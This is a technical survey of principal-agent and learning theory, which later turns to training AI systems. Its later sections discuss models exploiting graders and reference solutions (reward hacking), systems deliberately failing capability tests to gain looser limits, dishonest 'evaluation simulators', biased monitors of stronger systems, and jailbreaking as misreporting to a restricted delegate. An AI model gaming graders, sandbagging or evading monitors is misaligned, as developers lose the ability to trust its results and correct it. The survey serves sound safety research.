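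Learning takes much longer if the agent has a private source of information, such as another review site. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study agents who choose between two actions. The principal doesn't know how the agents' outside source works, but the source always works the same way. The principal gradually varies how strongly its own message favours one action, and agents who received the same private signal change their choice at the same point. From the location of this jump in behaviour, the principal can infer what the signal implies, and from its size, how common the signal is. Regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. However, the principal must know the prior, both parties' payoffs and the number of possible private signals, and calculating its final policy takes exponential time.

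If agents may have seen the results of earlier visits, limiting recommendations to those everyone would follow can be too restrictive. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which A's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Half of all visitors privately know the full history, and the site can't tell which ones. If A is worth more than 0.4, informed visitors will not try B, so A is the only recommendation everyone would follow. Nobody then explores B, which lowers the average value per visitor by 0.072.

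The site can still achieve sublinear regret in this example if it does not limit itself to recommendations that every visitor would obey. Chakarov and colleagues let it send any message and assume only that visitors avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if another is at least as good in every situation the visitor considers possible and better in at least one. This assumption allows visitors to hold different beliefs and break ties in any way.

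The weaker assumption does not always make learning possible. Chakarov and colleagues construct other cases with private information in which no policy achieves sublinear regret. They also construct cases without private information in which obedient recommendations succeed but no policy works for every undominated choice. In another example, sublinear regret is possible if visitors avoid all dominated actions, but not if they sometimes choose one that is only slightly worse.

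## Agents who learn or plan ahead

In the last section, visitors had to work out what a recommendation implied and trust the site to follow its announced policy. A business that deals with the same platform every day can instead learn from experience and do more of what has worked. The platform, as principal, then infers what the business wants from its choices, so a business that plans ahead can choose in ways that mislead the platform.

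### What a principal can earn from an agent that learns

Lin and Chen compare the principal's average payoff with a benchmark U*, the most the principal could earn per round if the agent knew the principal's strategy and always responded optimally. In their model, the agent does not know the strategy and learns from past rounds how to respond to each message.

Suppose the principal uses the same strategy in each of T rounds and the agent's total regret is at most Reg. The agent's responses then fall short of the best response by at most δ = Reg/T on average. The principal therefore needs a strategy that works well for every response within δ of the best. Lin and Chen prove that such a strategy guarantees the principal at least U* minus a term of order √(Reg/T).

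The upper limit applies to agents with low swap regret. An agent has swap regret if it would have done better by replacing every use of one action with another action. If swap regret is at most SReg, the principal cannot exceed U* by more than order SReg/T, even if it knows the agent's algorithm and keeps changing its strategy. When both regrets equal √T and T is a million, the principal can fall below U* by about 0.032 per round or exceed it by about 0.001, up to constants.

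The new restaurant example shows why the two are so different. The site's best plan recommends 3/7 of the bad restaurants and leaves users indifferent, so a user who ignored every recommendation would have no regret. To get a learning user to follow its advice, the site has to recommend fewer bad restaurants, so that following the advice is better than ignoring it by some margin m. The site loses visits in proportion to m, and the user can still ignore a share of recommendations proportional to δ/m. The total loss is smallest when m is about √δ. With δ = 0.001, the site should recommend 38% of the bad restaurants. The user may then ignore 6% of its recommendations, and visits fall from 60% to 53%.

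The site gains much less from errors in its favour. The user loses 0.5 on each unnecessary visit to a bad restaurant, so an average regret of 0.001 allows visits to rise only from 60% to 60.2%. The constants in the general theorem are far looser, and for this example they guarantee only that visits are at least about 10% and at most 63%.

### Exploiting an agent with low regret

Low regret in the ordinary sense does not protect an agent from a principal that changes its strategy over time. Many learning algorithms, including Exp3, nearly always choose the action that would have paid best on average so far. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* describes a simple way for a principal to exploit them, by paying a share of the proceeds at first and then nothing.

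In the following example, constructed for this report, each success is worth 1 to the principal, and the table shows the worker's payoff at three rates of pay.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost | Payoff at 0.5 per success | Payoff at 0.25 | Payoff at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Full | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.35 |

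The best fixed rate is 0.5, or slightly more to break the tie, at which the worker makes full effort and the principal earns 0.5 per round. The principal can earn more by paying 0.5 in the first half of the game and nothing in the second. During the second half, the average rate since the start falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and moderate effort gives the worker the best average payoff at every rate in between. The worker therefore makes moderate effort for no pay. The principal earns 0.5 per round in the first half and 0.6 in the second, or 0.55 on average.

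The worker first gains 0.15 per round, then loses the same amount, and ends with nothing. No fixed level of effort would have earned more, so the worker has no regret in the ordinary sense. But it has swap regret of 0.075 per round on average, because it would have earned that much more by not working whenever it chose moderate effort. The principal here exploits the worker's low regret, much as colluding arms can exploit a principal's.

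Lin and Chen prove that a principal can also earn much more than U* in persuasion problems by swapping the meanings of its messages halfway through. This doesn't work against an agent with low swap regret, because each action the agent takes is close to optimal on average over the rounds in which it takes it. The principal's average strategy over those rounds could therefore be part of a fixed plan that the agent would be nearly willing to follow, and no such plan earns much more than U*.

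This argument assumes that the agent has no private information. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) studies an agent with a fixed private type, such as a firm that knows its own costs. An adaptive principal can manipulate every algorithm with low ordinary regret, including those with low swap regret, and eventually extract the agent's entire surplus. The paper constructs an algorithm that prevents this by continually testing whether the principal's policy has changed.

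### Learning without a shared prior

U* also assumes that the principal knows the probability of each state of the world. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops this assumption. In its example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, a regulator decides whether to approve the drug, and both later learn whether the drug was good. Good and bad drugs can arrive in any order. The company wants low policy regret against the best fixed trial design.

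Since no algorithm can achieve that against every opponent, Camara and colleagues restrict the regulator's behaviour. They require it to have low counterfactual internal regret, which means it must do well given all the information that its behaviour under other trial designs would reveal. Low swap regret is not enough, because a regulator that secretly knows which drugs are good could punish the company for an early choice of trial and still do as well as an uninformed regulator.

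The company ignores past approvals and designs each trial using only the quality of past drugs. The regulator therefore cannot influence future trials and has no reason to feign anything. The company forecasts the quality of the next drug and chooses a trial that works well even if the regulator's response is only approximately optimal.

If the regulator knows no more than the company, the company's average regret goes to zero, but the bound on it falls extremely slowly. With two levels of quality and the best choice of parameters, the bound after T drugs is of order T^(−1/24), which is 0.56 per drug after a million, even if the regulator makes no mistakes. If the regulator may know more than the company, the bound also includes a term that need not shrink, which is the difference between the company's guaranteed payoff under the worst information the regulator could have and its payoff under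 the best.

### Inferring what an agent wants from what it chooses

In Camara and colleagues' model, the principal knows the agent's payoffs, so it can ignore the agent's choices. Often, though, the principal doesn't know the payoffs and can only infer them from those choices. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives the example of a utility that pays another company to reserve battery capacity for the grid. The utility sees how much capacity the company reserves, but not its profits.

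In each round, the principal offers a payment for each of the agent's options and sees which one the agent picks. Suppose option A is worth 0.7 to the agent and option B is worth 0.4. The agent picks B only if the payment for B is at least 0.3 higher than the payment for A. By varying the payments, the principal can learn this difference but not the values themselves, because adding the same amount to both values would not change any choice. The principal needs only the difference, since it is the lowest payment that gets the agent to choose B. If B is worth 0.5 more than A to the principal, the principal gains 0.2 by paying 0.3.

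The agent in this model is still learning its own payoffs, so some of its choices are mistakes. Dogan and colleagues assume that, after an initial period, the probability of a mistake in round t is at most

k √(ln 2t / t)

for some constant k. With k = 1, this is 23% in round 100 and 0.4% in round one million. The principal estimates the differences that make the agent's past choices look as close to optimal as possible. It sometimes offers random payments to learn more, and otherwise pays the estimated minimum plus a safety buffer. The buffer shrinks only at a rate close to t^(−1/12), which leads to regret of order T^(11/12).

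*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) considers agents that choose the option with the highest sum of average past reward and offered payment. The payment needed changes as the agent learns. If B happens to start badly, the agent underrates it, and the principal has to pay more than 0.3 until further trials correct the agent's estimate.

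The algorithm finds the lowest effective payment for each option by repeatedly halving the range in which it may lie. Most algorithms of this kind permanently drop options that perform badly, but this one still pays the agent to take them occasionally, which makes later searches for the right payment more reliable. An agent that sometimes explores at random can send a search into the wrong half of the range. For such agents, the algorithm repeats each search several times, tests the resulting payments and uses medians to decide which options to drop.

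The table compares regret bounds for K options. The last column leaves out constants and, for Dogan and colleagues, the dependence on K.

| How the agent chooses | Source | Order of regret | With K = 2 and T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its average rewards so far | Liu and Ratliff | √(KT ln T) | 5,300 |
| By its average rewards, with some exploration | Liu and Ratliff | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) (ln T)^(2/3) | 73,000 |
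| By its true average payoffs, with some exploration | Dogan and colleagues | T^(11/12) √(ln T) | over 1,000,000 |
| Same | Liu and Ratliff | √(KT) (ln T)² | 270,000 |

The bound in the second row also covers the agents in the last two rows. At a million rounds, it is lower than the √T bound designed for those agents, because the √T bound includes logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT), because even a principal that knew the right payments would still face an ordinary bandit problem.

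All these results assume the agent is not trying to mislead the principal. As *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) points out, an agent could choose as if its payoffs were different, and the principal could then learn only those false payoffs. In the example, an agent that refused to choose B for less than 0.45 would eventually receive 0.45 instead of 0.3.

### Why a patient agent can defeat a trial period

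A common way to learn is explore-then-commit, in which the principal experiments for a fixed period and then sticks with what looked best. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* shows that a principal can overcome its lack of information this way if the agent is myopic, but that the problem is more complicated if the agent is not. A small pricing example, constructed for this report, shows why.

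A website sells T advertising slots one at a time to the same advertiser, whose value for a slot is uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum m that the site does not know. If m = 1, the best price is 0.5, and the site earns 0.25 per slot on average. A price that is off by x reduces average revenue per slot by x². Suppose the site tests prices on the first n slots and then fixes one price for the rest. That price is off by about 1/√n, so the site loses about 1/n on each remaining slot, or about T/n in total. It also loses an amount of order n during testing. The total loss, called regret, is smallest when n is about √T, and is then of order √T.

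The calculation assumes that the advertiser buys whenever a slot is worth more to it than the price. With a million slots, the test covers 1,000 of them. A patient advertiser can act during the test as if m were 0.5, by buying only when half its value exceeds the price. This costs it at most 0.125 per slot, or 125 in total. The site then sets a price of 0.25, which gains the advertiser an extra 0.156 per slot, or about 156,000 over the rest of the game. The site loses 0.0625 on each of those slots, so its regret is linear in the number of slots. The advertiser would still gain from the deception even if the site tested prices on half of all slots.

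### Waiting before using the data

The advertiser in the example values a payoff a million rounds away as much as one today. If an agent cares less about later payoffs, the principal can remove most of the benefit of misleading it by reacting slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* develops this into a general method, which treats a patient agent as a myopic one that makes small errors. However, reacting slowly makes the principal learn less efficiently.

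*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) applies the idea to an agent that has a new private type each round, reports a type to the principal, and takes an action the principal cannot see. The principal initially knows neither side's payoffs. The agent knows everything, including the principal's algorithm, but discounts a payoff ℓ rounds from now by a factor of γ^ℓ, where γ is below 1.

If the principal does not use a round's data for the next ℓ rounds, and payoffs lie between −B and B, then misleading the principal in that round can bring the agent a later gain of at most

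2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

The agent will therefore never give up more than this bound in the current round. With B = 1, keeping the bound below 0.001 requires a delay of 94 rounds if γ is 0.9, 1,215 rounds if γ is 0.99, and about 14,500 rounds if γ is 0.999. To create the delay, the principal keeps each plan in place for a block of ℓ + 1 rounds and learns only from the first round of the block.

The principal in *Learning to Lead* does not know γ, so it sets ℓ to about (ln n)², where n is the number of blocks. As n grows, γ^ℓ then eventually falls faster than any power of n, whatever γ is. The agent may therefore be as patient as we like, provided that γ is a fixed number below 1 and the game is long enough. The guarantee does not cover an agent that doesn't discount at all. (The follower described earlier could be fully patient because a budget limited its manipulation.)

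The game may have to be extremely long before the algorithm's delay protects the principal. With a million rounds, the delay is 81 rounds. If γ is 0.9, the agent can then gain at most 0.004 from misleading the principal in any one round. If γ is 0.99, the bound on that gain is 89, which is too large to offer any protection, and the delay would not reach 1,215 rounds until the game had more than 10^17 rounds. A principal that knew γ could choose a delay of 1,215 rounds from the start and would still have about 820 blocks in a million rounds.

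### Finding the agent's preferences and keeping it honest

Once the agent is nearly myopic, its reports reveal its preferences, which Wu and colleagues identify using what they call sector tests. Suppose the principal has three possible actions. Only how strongly a type favours each action relative to the others matters, and this corresponds to a direction on a circle. The principal offers a menu of lotteries over its actions. Each lottery also has a direction, and the agent picks the lottery whose direction is closest to its own.

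A test offers lotteries at the angles α − δ, α and α + δ. If the agent ever picks the middle one, some type's direction must lie within δ/2 of α. The principal repeats the offer often enough for every type to come up, then splits the sector in half and tests each half. Twenty halvings narrow a semicircle to less than 0.0002 degrees. When there are more than three actions, the principal finds one angle at a time and then matches up the angles that belong to the same type. The method works without identifying which type is which.

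In the second stage, the principal looks for the plan that earns it the most, using a version of UCB for payoffs that are linear in the plan. It considers only plans under which honest reporting beats every false report by a small margin, for all preferences consistent with the tests. The margin offsets the remaining errors in the principal's estimates and the small gain the agent could still get by misleading it.

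Strategic regret, measured against the best plan for a myopic agent, is then at most √T (ln T)³ times a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. At a million rounds, √T (ln T)³ alone is about 2.6 million, more than the number of rounds, and the algorithm uses more than half of the rounds for the first stage. The result proves that a patient agent with private information need not cause linear regret, but the algorithm isn't practical.

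### Being honest with one's own delegate

People increasingly leave dealings with a platform to an automated delegate, such as software that bids for advertisers or a language model that carries out tasks. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when it is best for people to describe their wishes honestly to their own delegate. The delegate follows a fixed rule that turns each possible report into an action. Dube proves that the most a person can gain by misreporting is

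payoff of the best action they could induce − payoff of the action an honest report induces

Dube calls this difference the delegate's within-range regret. The proof is that by choosing what to report, the person can bring about any action the delegate would take for some report, and no others. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when it already leads to the best of these actions.

A delegate can choose badly without giving anyone a reason to lie. For example, a delegate that always takes the same action has zero within-range regret, which counts only actions the person could induce, however poor that action is. Ordinary regret also counts actions the person could not induce, and it was higher than within-range regret in 58% of 60,000 random games.

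If a delegate bids whatever value an advertiser reports, the advertiser should be honest in a second-price auction, where bidding one's true value is optimal. In a first-price auction, an advertiser that values the item at 1 and reports this honestly earns nothing, because it pays 1 whenever it wins. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, reporting 0.5 instead earns 0.25 on average, which is the delegate's within-range regret. Dube notes Kolumbus and Nisan's finding that the pattern reverses for delegates that learn to bid by minimising regret. Advertisers should then be honest in first-price auctions but can gain by misreporting in second-price ones.

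Restricting a delegate can also give the person it acts for a reason to lie to it. Suppose a safety rule limits an advertiser's delegate to first-price bids of 40% of the reported value when the best bid is 50%. The advertiser can get the best bid by reporting 1.25 times its true value. With a value of 1, this raises its expected payoff from 0.24 to 0.25 and defeats the purpose of the rule. More generally, honesty cannot be optimal if a restriction stops the honest report from producing the person's best outcome but lets another report produce it. To keep people honest, the restriction must either rule out that outcome for every report or still let the honest report produce it.

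Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and inflating the report was advantageous with every model. Dube sees the same incentive behind prompt engineering and jailbreaking, though a report that gets around a restriction may be hard to find. The theorem also assumes that the delegate's rule stays fixed. If the delegate learns from the reports it receives, a false report can also change what it does in later rounds, so the immediate gain no longer measures the whole incentive to lie.

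## Training AI systems on graders they can game

When a company trains an AI system by reinforcement learning, the company is the principal and the system is the agent. The proxy is a score from a grader, which may be a set of software tests or a reward model (a second AI system that predicts which answers people will prefer). Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The true payoff is what the company wanted the score to measure, such as working code.

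Developers' own reports show how far reward can diverge from legitimate performance. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which the model could access reference solutions. In one coding environment, it exploited them in 12.33% of its attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so at most about 16% of all attempts earned a reward legitimately. The developers then removed the leaks they had found. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions, along with a second model that examined every submission that passed the tests. Submissions that this judge classified as successful hacks earned no reward.

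Reinforcement learning seems to encourage models to exploit their graders. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models on the same tasks. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of cases in this comparison, while R1-Zero, a sibling tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey warns against pooling such rates across benchmarks, because they depend heavily on the tasks and on what the model can access.

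### Where training differs from a contract

A reward in training is only a number, so a developer can multiply it by a thousand without spending more money, unlike an employer raising wages. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that, in theory, a developer with free and unlimited rewards can induce any outcome from a group of agents by scoring what they report about one another. This requires that agents with different preferences or abilities also hold different beliefs about the others, and that the developer knows how those beliefs vary.

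Training also changes the agent. Auction rules make honesty profitable for a bidder whose preferences are fixed. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that developers instead try to shape an AI system's preferences, so that it will still be honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers.

A flawed grader can do lasting damage. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to exploit one grader also gamed a different coding benchmark, using a different trick. Qwen3-8B's rate of gaming the second benchmark rose from 3% to 17% during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finds that training on reward hacking makes models more responsive to what they believe the grader prefers.

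Nobody knows exactly what a trained system wants, or whether it wants anything. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that "preferences" can simply be shorthand for consistent choices. Developers also may not know everything a system can do. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example of why this matters. Economists have shown that linear pay is best when a principal does not know which actions an agent can take, but the proof assumes that none of those actions could do severe harm.

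### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no amount of engineering will eliminate reward hacking. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a system's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The grader's output has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The system's effort responds to the grader.
4. The system has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
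5. Each tool a system can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of all pairs of tools.

The first four are meant to prove that a system neglects whatever the grader does not measure. The model is a version of the multi-task problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom studied. The developer gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ and the grader gives it rᵢ. The system acts as if its own weights were

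λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured dimensions, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others

where λ is the extent to which the grader, and not the developer's goals, drives its behaviour.

Suppose a coding system divides its effort between correctness, which the tests measure, and readability, which they do not. The developer values both equally, so both weights are 1. Let r = 1 for correctness and λ = 0.5, and let quality on each dimension be the square root of effort. The system then weights correctness at 1 and readability at 0.5. It spends 80% of its effort on correctness instead of the ideal 50%, which lowers total quality by 5%.

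The result depends on the formula for the system's weights, in which unmeasured dimensions earn no reward, and does not follow from the axioms alone. A grader that reports a single number satisfies the second axiom, but if that number equals the developer's true payoff, the system will divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score can steer a system in only one direction, but that is enough if the direction is right. Real graders do leave things out, so the conclusion is often right in practice, but because of those omissions and not because graders are finite.

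The fifth axiom is supposed to show that the problem gets worse as systems use more tools. Suppose one in ten pairs of tools adds a dimension, and the developer can grade five dimensions per tool. With 100 tools, there are at least 595 dimensions, and the developer can grade 500. With 1,000 tools, there are at least 50,950, and the developer can grade only 5,000, about a tenth.

In Wang and Huang's model, the distortion does not necessarily grow as coverage shrinks, although they conclude that it does. If the coding example had many equally valuable dimensions, the loss of quality would be 5.1% when the grader covers half of them, 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and only 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. When coverage is that low, the system has little to gain from the grader, so it divides most of its effort according to the developer's weights. The loss would be much larger if λ were close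 to 1.

Wang and Huang also propose an index that developers could calculate before releasing a system, the ratio of the system's weight on a dimension to the developer's. The index can help explain flattery. If raters cannot easily tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the grader will give too much weight to pleasing people. However, the index is only meaningful for comparing dimensions. They state that a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but if r is 0.8 in the coding example, correctness has an index of 0.9 and still gets 76% of the effort, well above the ideal 50%.

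They conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable systems would put some of their effort into becoming harder to evaluate.

### Errors that a system can learn

Whether a grader's mistakes do harm depends on whether the system can predict them. Suppose a model has to say whether programs work, and a grader rewards the answers it marks as correct. One grader gets a random 10% of programs wrong. Another always approves programs that fail only under heavy load, which are also 10% of the total, and gets the rest right. A model that always answers correctly earns a reward 90% of the time from either grader.

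No strategy can do better with the first grader, because its mistakes are unpredictable. With the second, a model can earn a reward every time by saying what the grader will believe. More training data makes this worse, because the model learns the grader's blind spot more accurately.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. They call a system robustly capable if it chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most likely to be true. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. It becomes an "evaluation simulator", which predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief.

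Perfect feedback during training does not fully solve the problem. As long as the grader is always right, an honest system and an evaluation simulator give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Their answers differ only on later, harder questions that the grader would get wrong. A second theorem shows that training may therefore produce the simulator if the training method does not favor one robustly capable system over another.

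The theorem does not establish how likely that is. A training method might favour honest systems, and one that uses a system's internals as well as its behaviour could in principle distinguish honest systems from dishonest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers represent the world using the same variables, which may make honesty easier to define than it is in reality.

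### Raters who want to influence the model

Errors in a reward model can also come from people who deliberately give false feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters who compare pairs of answers and want the finished model to suit their own tastes. The developer wants to maximise the raters' average payoff, where each rater's payoff is a weighted sum of d features of the model's behaviour.

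Suppose five raters disagree about how formal a chatbot should be. Four mildly prefer informal answers, with a weight of −0.2 each, and the fifth prefers formal ones, with a weight of 0.5. The average is −0.06, so the developer makes the chatbot informal. If the fifth rater exaggerates and answers as if their weight were 1, the average rises to 0.04 and the chatbot becomes formal. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can reduce the average payoff from nearly the maximum to almost nothing.

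A method is strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every rater. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average payoff in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof treats the raters as voters. By a classic theorem of voting theory, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter, even when everyone else disagrees, or always choose between the same two candidates, even when nobody likes either.

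Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their algorithm estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. In the chatbot example, the median is −0.2 whether or not the fifth rater exaggerates. However, the median also ignores genuine strong preferences. If the fifth rater's true weight were 1, a formal chatbot would give the group a higher total payoff, but the algorithm would still choose an informal one.

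With n comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most an amount of order √(d/n) by lying, and the loss in average payoff is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours. The second term grows with the number of raters, so each of them has to provide far more data as the group gets larger. With 100 raters, the two terms are equal only when each rater has compared a million pairs of answers. The loss can vanish in large groups only if the median rater and the average rater want the same thing.

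### Rewards that exaggerate what the user wants

Even an accurate reward model may not be the best reward to optimise, because the usual KL penalty preserves the biases of the model the developer started from. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game in which the developer moves first.

In one example, the original model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. The model's best response to a reward r under a penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1 and the user's true values as rewards, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 23%, and the user's average payoff is 1.23. With rewards of 0 for the slanted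 answer and 3 for the neutral one, that probability rises to 69% and the payoff to 1.69.

Larger rewards pull the system further from the original model and make reward hacking more likely, so Wang and colleagues limit rewards to between 0 and some bound B. They prove that the best reward is then B for every answer worth more to the user than a threshold, and 0 for every answer worth less. The threshold equals the user's average payoff after training with these rewards. Making an answer more likely raises this average if the answer is worth more than the average and lowers it if the answer is worth less, so every above-average answer should get the largest reward allowed.

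The theorem assumes that the learned reward model gives the user's true payoff. If the model is only a proxy for that payoff, a sharp threshold can magnify its errors. With B = 3, the rule multiplies the odds of an answer just above the threshold by about 20 relative to one just below, so slightly overrating an answer can greatly raise its odds. Wang and colleagues use a smoother version in practice.

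They tested the new method by using it to steer fixed models with about eight billion parameters as the models generated text. The method achieved the highest average reward in every setting, for example 3.33 compared with 3.23 for the ordinary reward. However, the same reward model both guided and scored the answers. As a separate check, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers, and it rated the new method's answers as better than or equal to the ordinary method's in 66.8% of comparisons.

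### Systems that can hide what they can do

Developers often decide how much freedom to give a system after testing its abilities, which gives a capable system a reason to do badly on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues adapt Myerson's framework to this situation, with an agent whose preferences, information and abilities are private. The agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more, because it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. The developer therefore has fewer lies to deter, whether the agent only lies or also disobeys.

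In the main example, the right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer loses (a − θ)² when the system takes action a. The system knows θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, and it cannot take actions above its capability c. The developer can use the system's test score to set an upper limit on the system's actions, such as a spending limit.

If the developer knew c and b, the best limit would be the lower of 1 − b and c. A limit L matters only when θ is above L − b, and the right action then averages (1 + L − b)/2. The best limit equals that average, so L = 1 − b.

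Suppose a weak system has a capability of 0.6 and a bias of 0.1, while a strong one has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The best limits are 0.6 for the weak system and 0.5 for the strong one. The strong system would then deliberately fail the test to get the higher limit. To prevent this, the developer must not give the weak system a higher limit than the strong one. If both systems are equally likely, the developer does best by setting both limits at 0.6, so testing brings no benefit.

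If more capable systems are less biased, the developer should give them higher limits anyway, so they have no reason to hide their abilities. The developer then does as well as if it knew everything. Both conclusions assume that the developer knows how bias varies with capability, which is one of the main things developers are unsure about.

### A biased monitor

A developer may also ask a weaker but more trusted AI system to monitor a stronger one. In the same model, suppose the monitor has its own bias w and can observe the strong system's bias b but not the right action θ. If the monitor can choose any reward for the strong system, it will make that system take the action θ + w, so the developer's loss is w².

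A developer sometimes does better with a less powerful monitor. Suppose w is 0.1, and the strong system has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise. If p is below about 9%, the developer does best when the monitor can only approve or reject the strong system's involvement. Between 9% and 12%, the monitor should also be able to restrict the system's actions, and above 12%, the monitor should set the rewards.

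Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of rewards that leads even a biased monitor to bring about exactly the action the developer wants. The monitor reports an estimate b̂ of the strong system's bias b, and the system's reward for an action a between 0 and 1 is −2b̂a. This reward cancels a bias of b̂, so the system behaves as if its bias were b − b̂ and chooses θ when the report is accurate.

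A monitor with w = 0.1 has an incentive to understate the system's bias by 0.1, so that the system chooses θ + 0.1. To deter this, the menu also includes two extreme actions, such as 1.6 and −0.6, with rewards set so that the system takes one of them only when its remaining bias pushes its preferred action above 1 or below 0. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the system chooses the monitor's preferred action 90% of the time and 1.6 the rest of the time. The monitor's average loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it reports the true bias.

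The developer does not need to know the strong system's bias, the monitor's bias or the right action. It does need to know:

- the form of both systems' preferences, and how strongly rewards count against them;
- the range of possible right actions and the possible biases of the strong system;
- an upper limit on the monitor's bias;
- that the monitor observes the strong system's bias accurately;
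- exactly which action the strong system takes.

The fourth condition is especially important. If the monitor's estimate is off by 0.03, the strong system takes an extreme action 3% of the time, and the developer's average loss is 0.0122. If the same monitor could choose any reward and its errors were equally likely in both directions, the loss would be 0.0109. The extreme actions would also have to be harmless enough to risk, which they would not be in many real applications.

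### Rewarding an auditor for finding mistakes

A monitor may also become careless when there is little left to find. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that can give a sound answer or bluff, and an auditor that can check the answer at a cost. In the only equilibrium of the basic game,

chance of a sound answer = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

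chance of an audit = solver's gain from bluffing / solver's loss from being caught

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for a catch, and loses 0.1 for each audit and 0.5 for each false alarm. The solver gains 0.5 by bluffing and loses 2 if caught. The solver then gives sound answers 60% of the time, and the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the solver's punishment leaves the share of sound answers at 60%, because the auditor responds by checking half as often. Raising the reward for a catch to 5 increases that share to 89%.

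Learning does not generally lead the two players to this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In their experiment, both players started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test intended to expose a mistake in the program. After each of 80 stages, a version of Thompson sampling chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next stage, favouring those that had led to good results for the developer. A correct answer was worth 1 to the developer, a caught mistake 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught mistake −1.

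One of the three main baselines trained the solver alone for the same number of training steps. The other two trained both players with fixed rewards, one for correctness only and the other for a more detailed set of outcomes. The table shows how often the solver submitted an incorrect program, as a share of all its attempts and refusals on held-out problems.

| Training method | Incorrect programs at the end |
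|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, detailed | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, correctness only | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate was 61.9% at the start of the adaptive run. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it was 56.75% with adaptive rewards and 84% with fixed rewards for correctness. Part of the improvement came from the adaptive solver declining to answer more often. It was right more often when it did answer, but it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the solver trained on correctness alone. It also did worse there than the original model on the developer's own scale. Agarwal and colleagues trained each method only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

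The experiment also depends on its final check, which used reliable tests to determine whether each program was correct. The results determined both players' rewards and guided the choice of reward scheme. If a solver could fool the tests, Thompson sampling would favour whichever rewards led it to do so.
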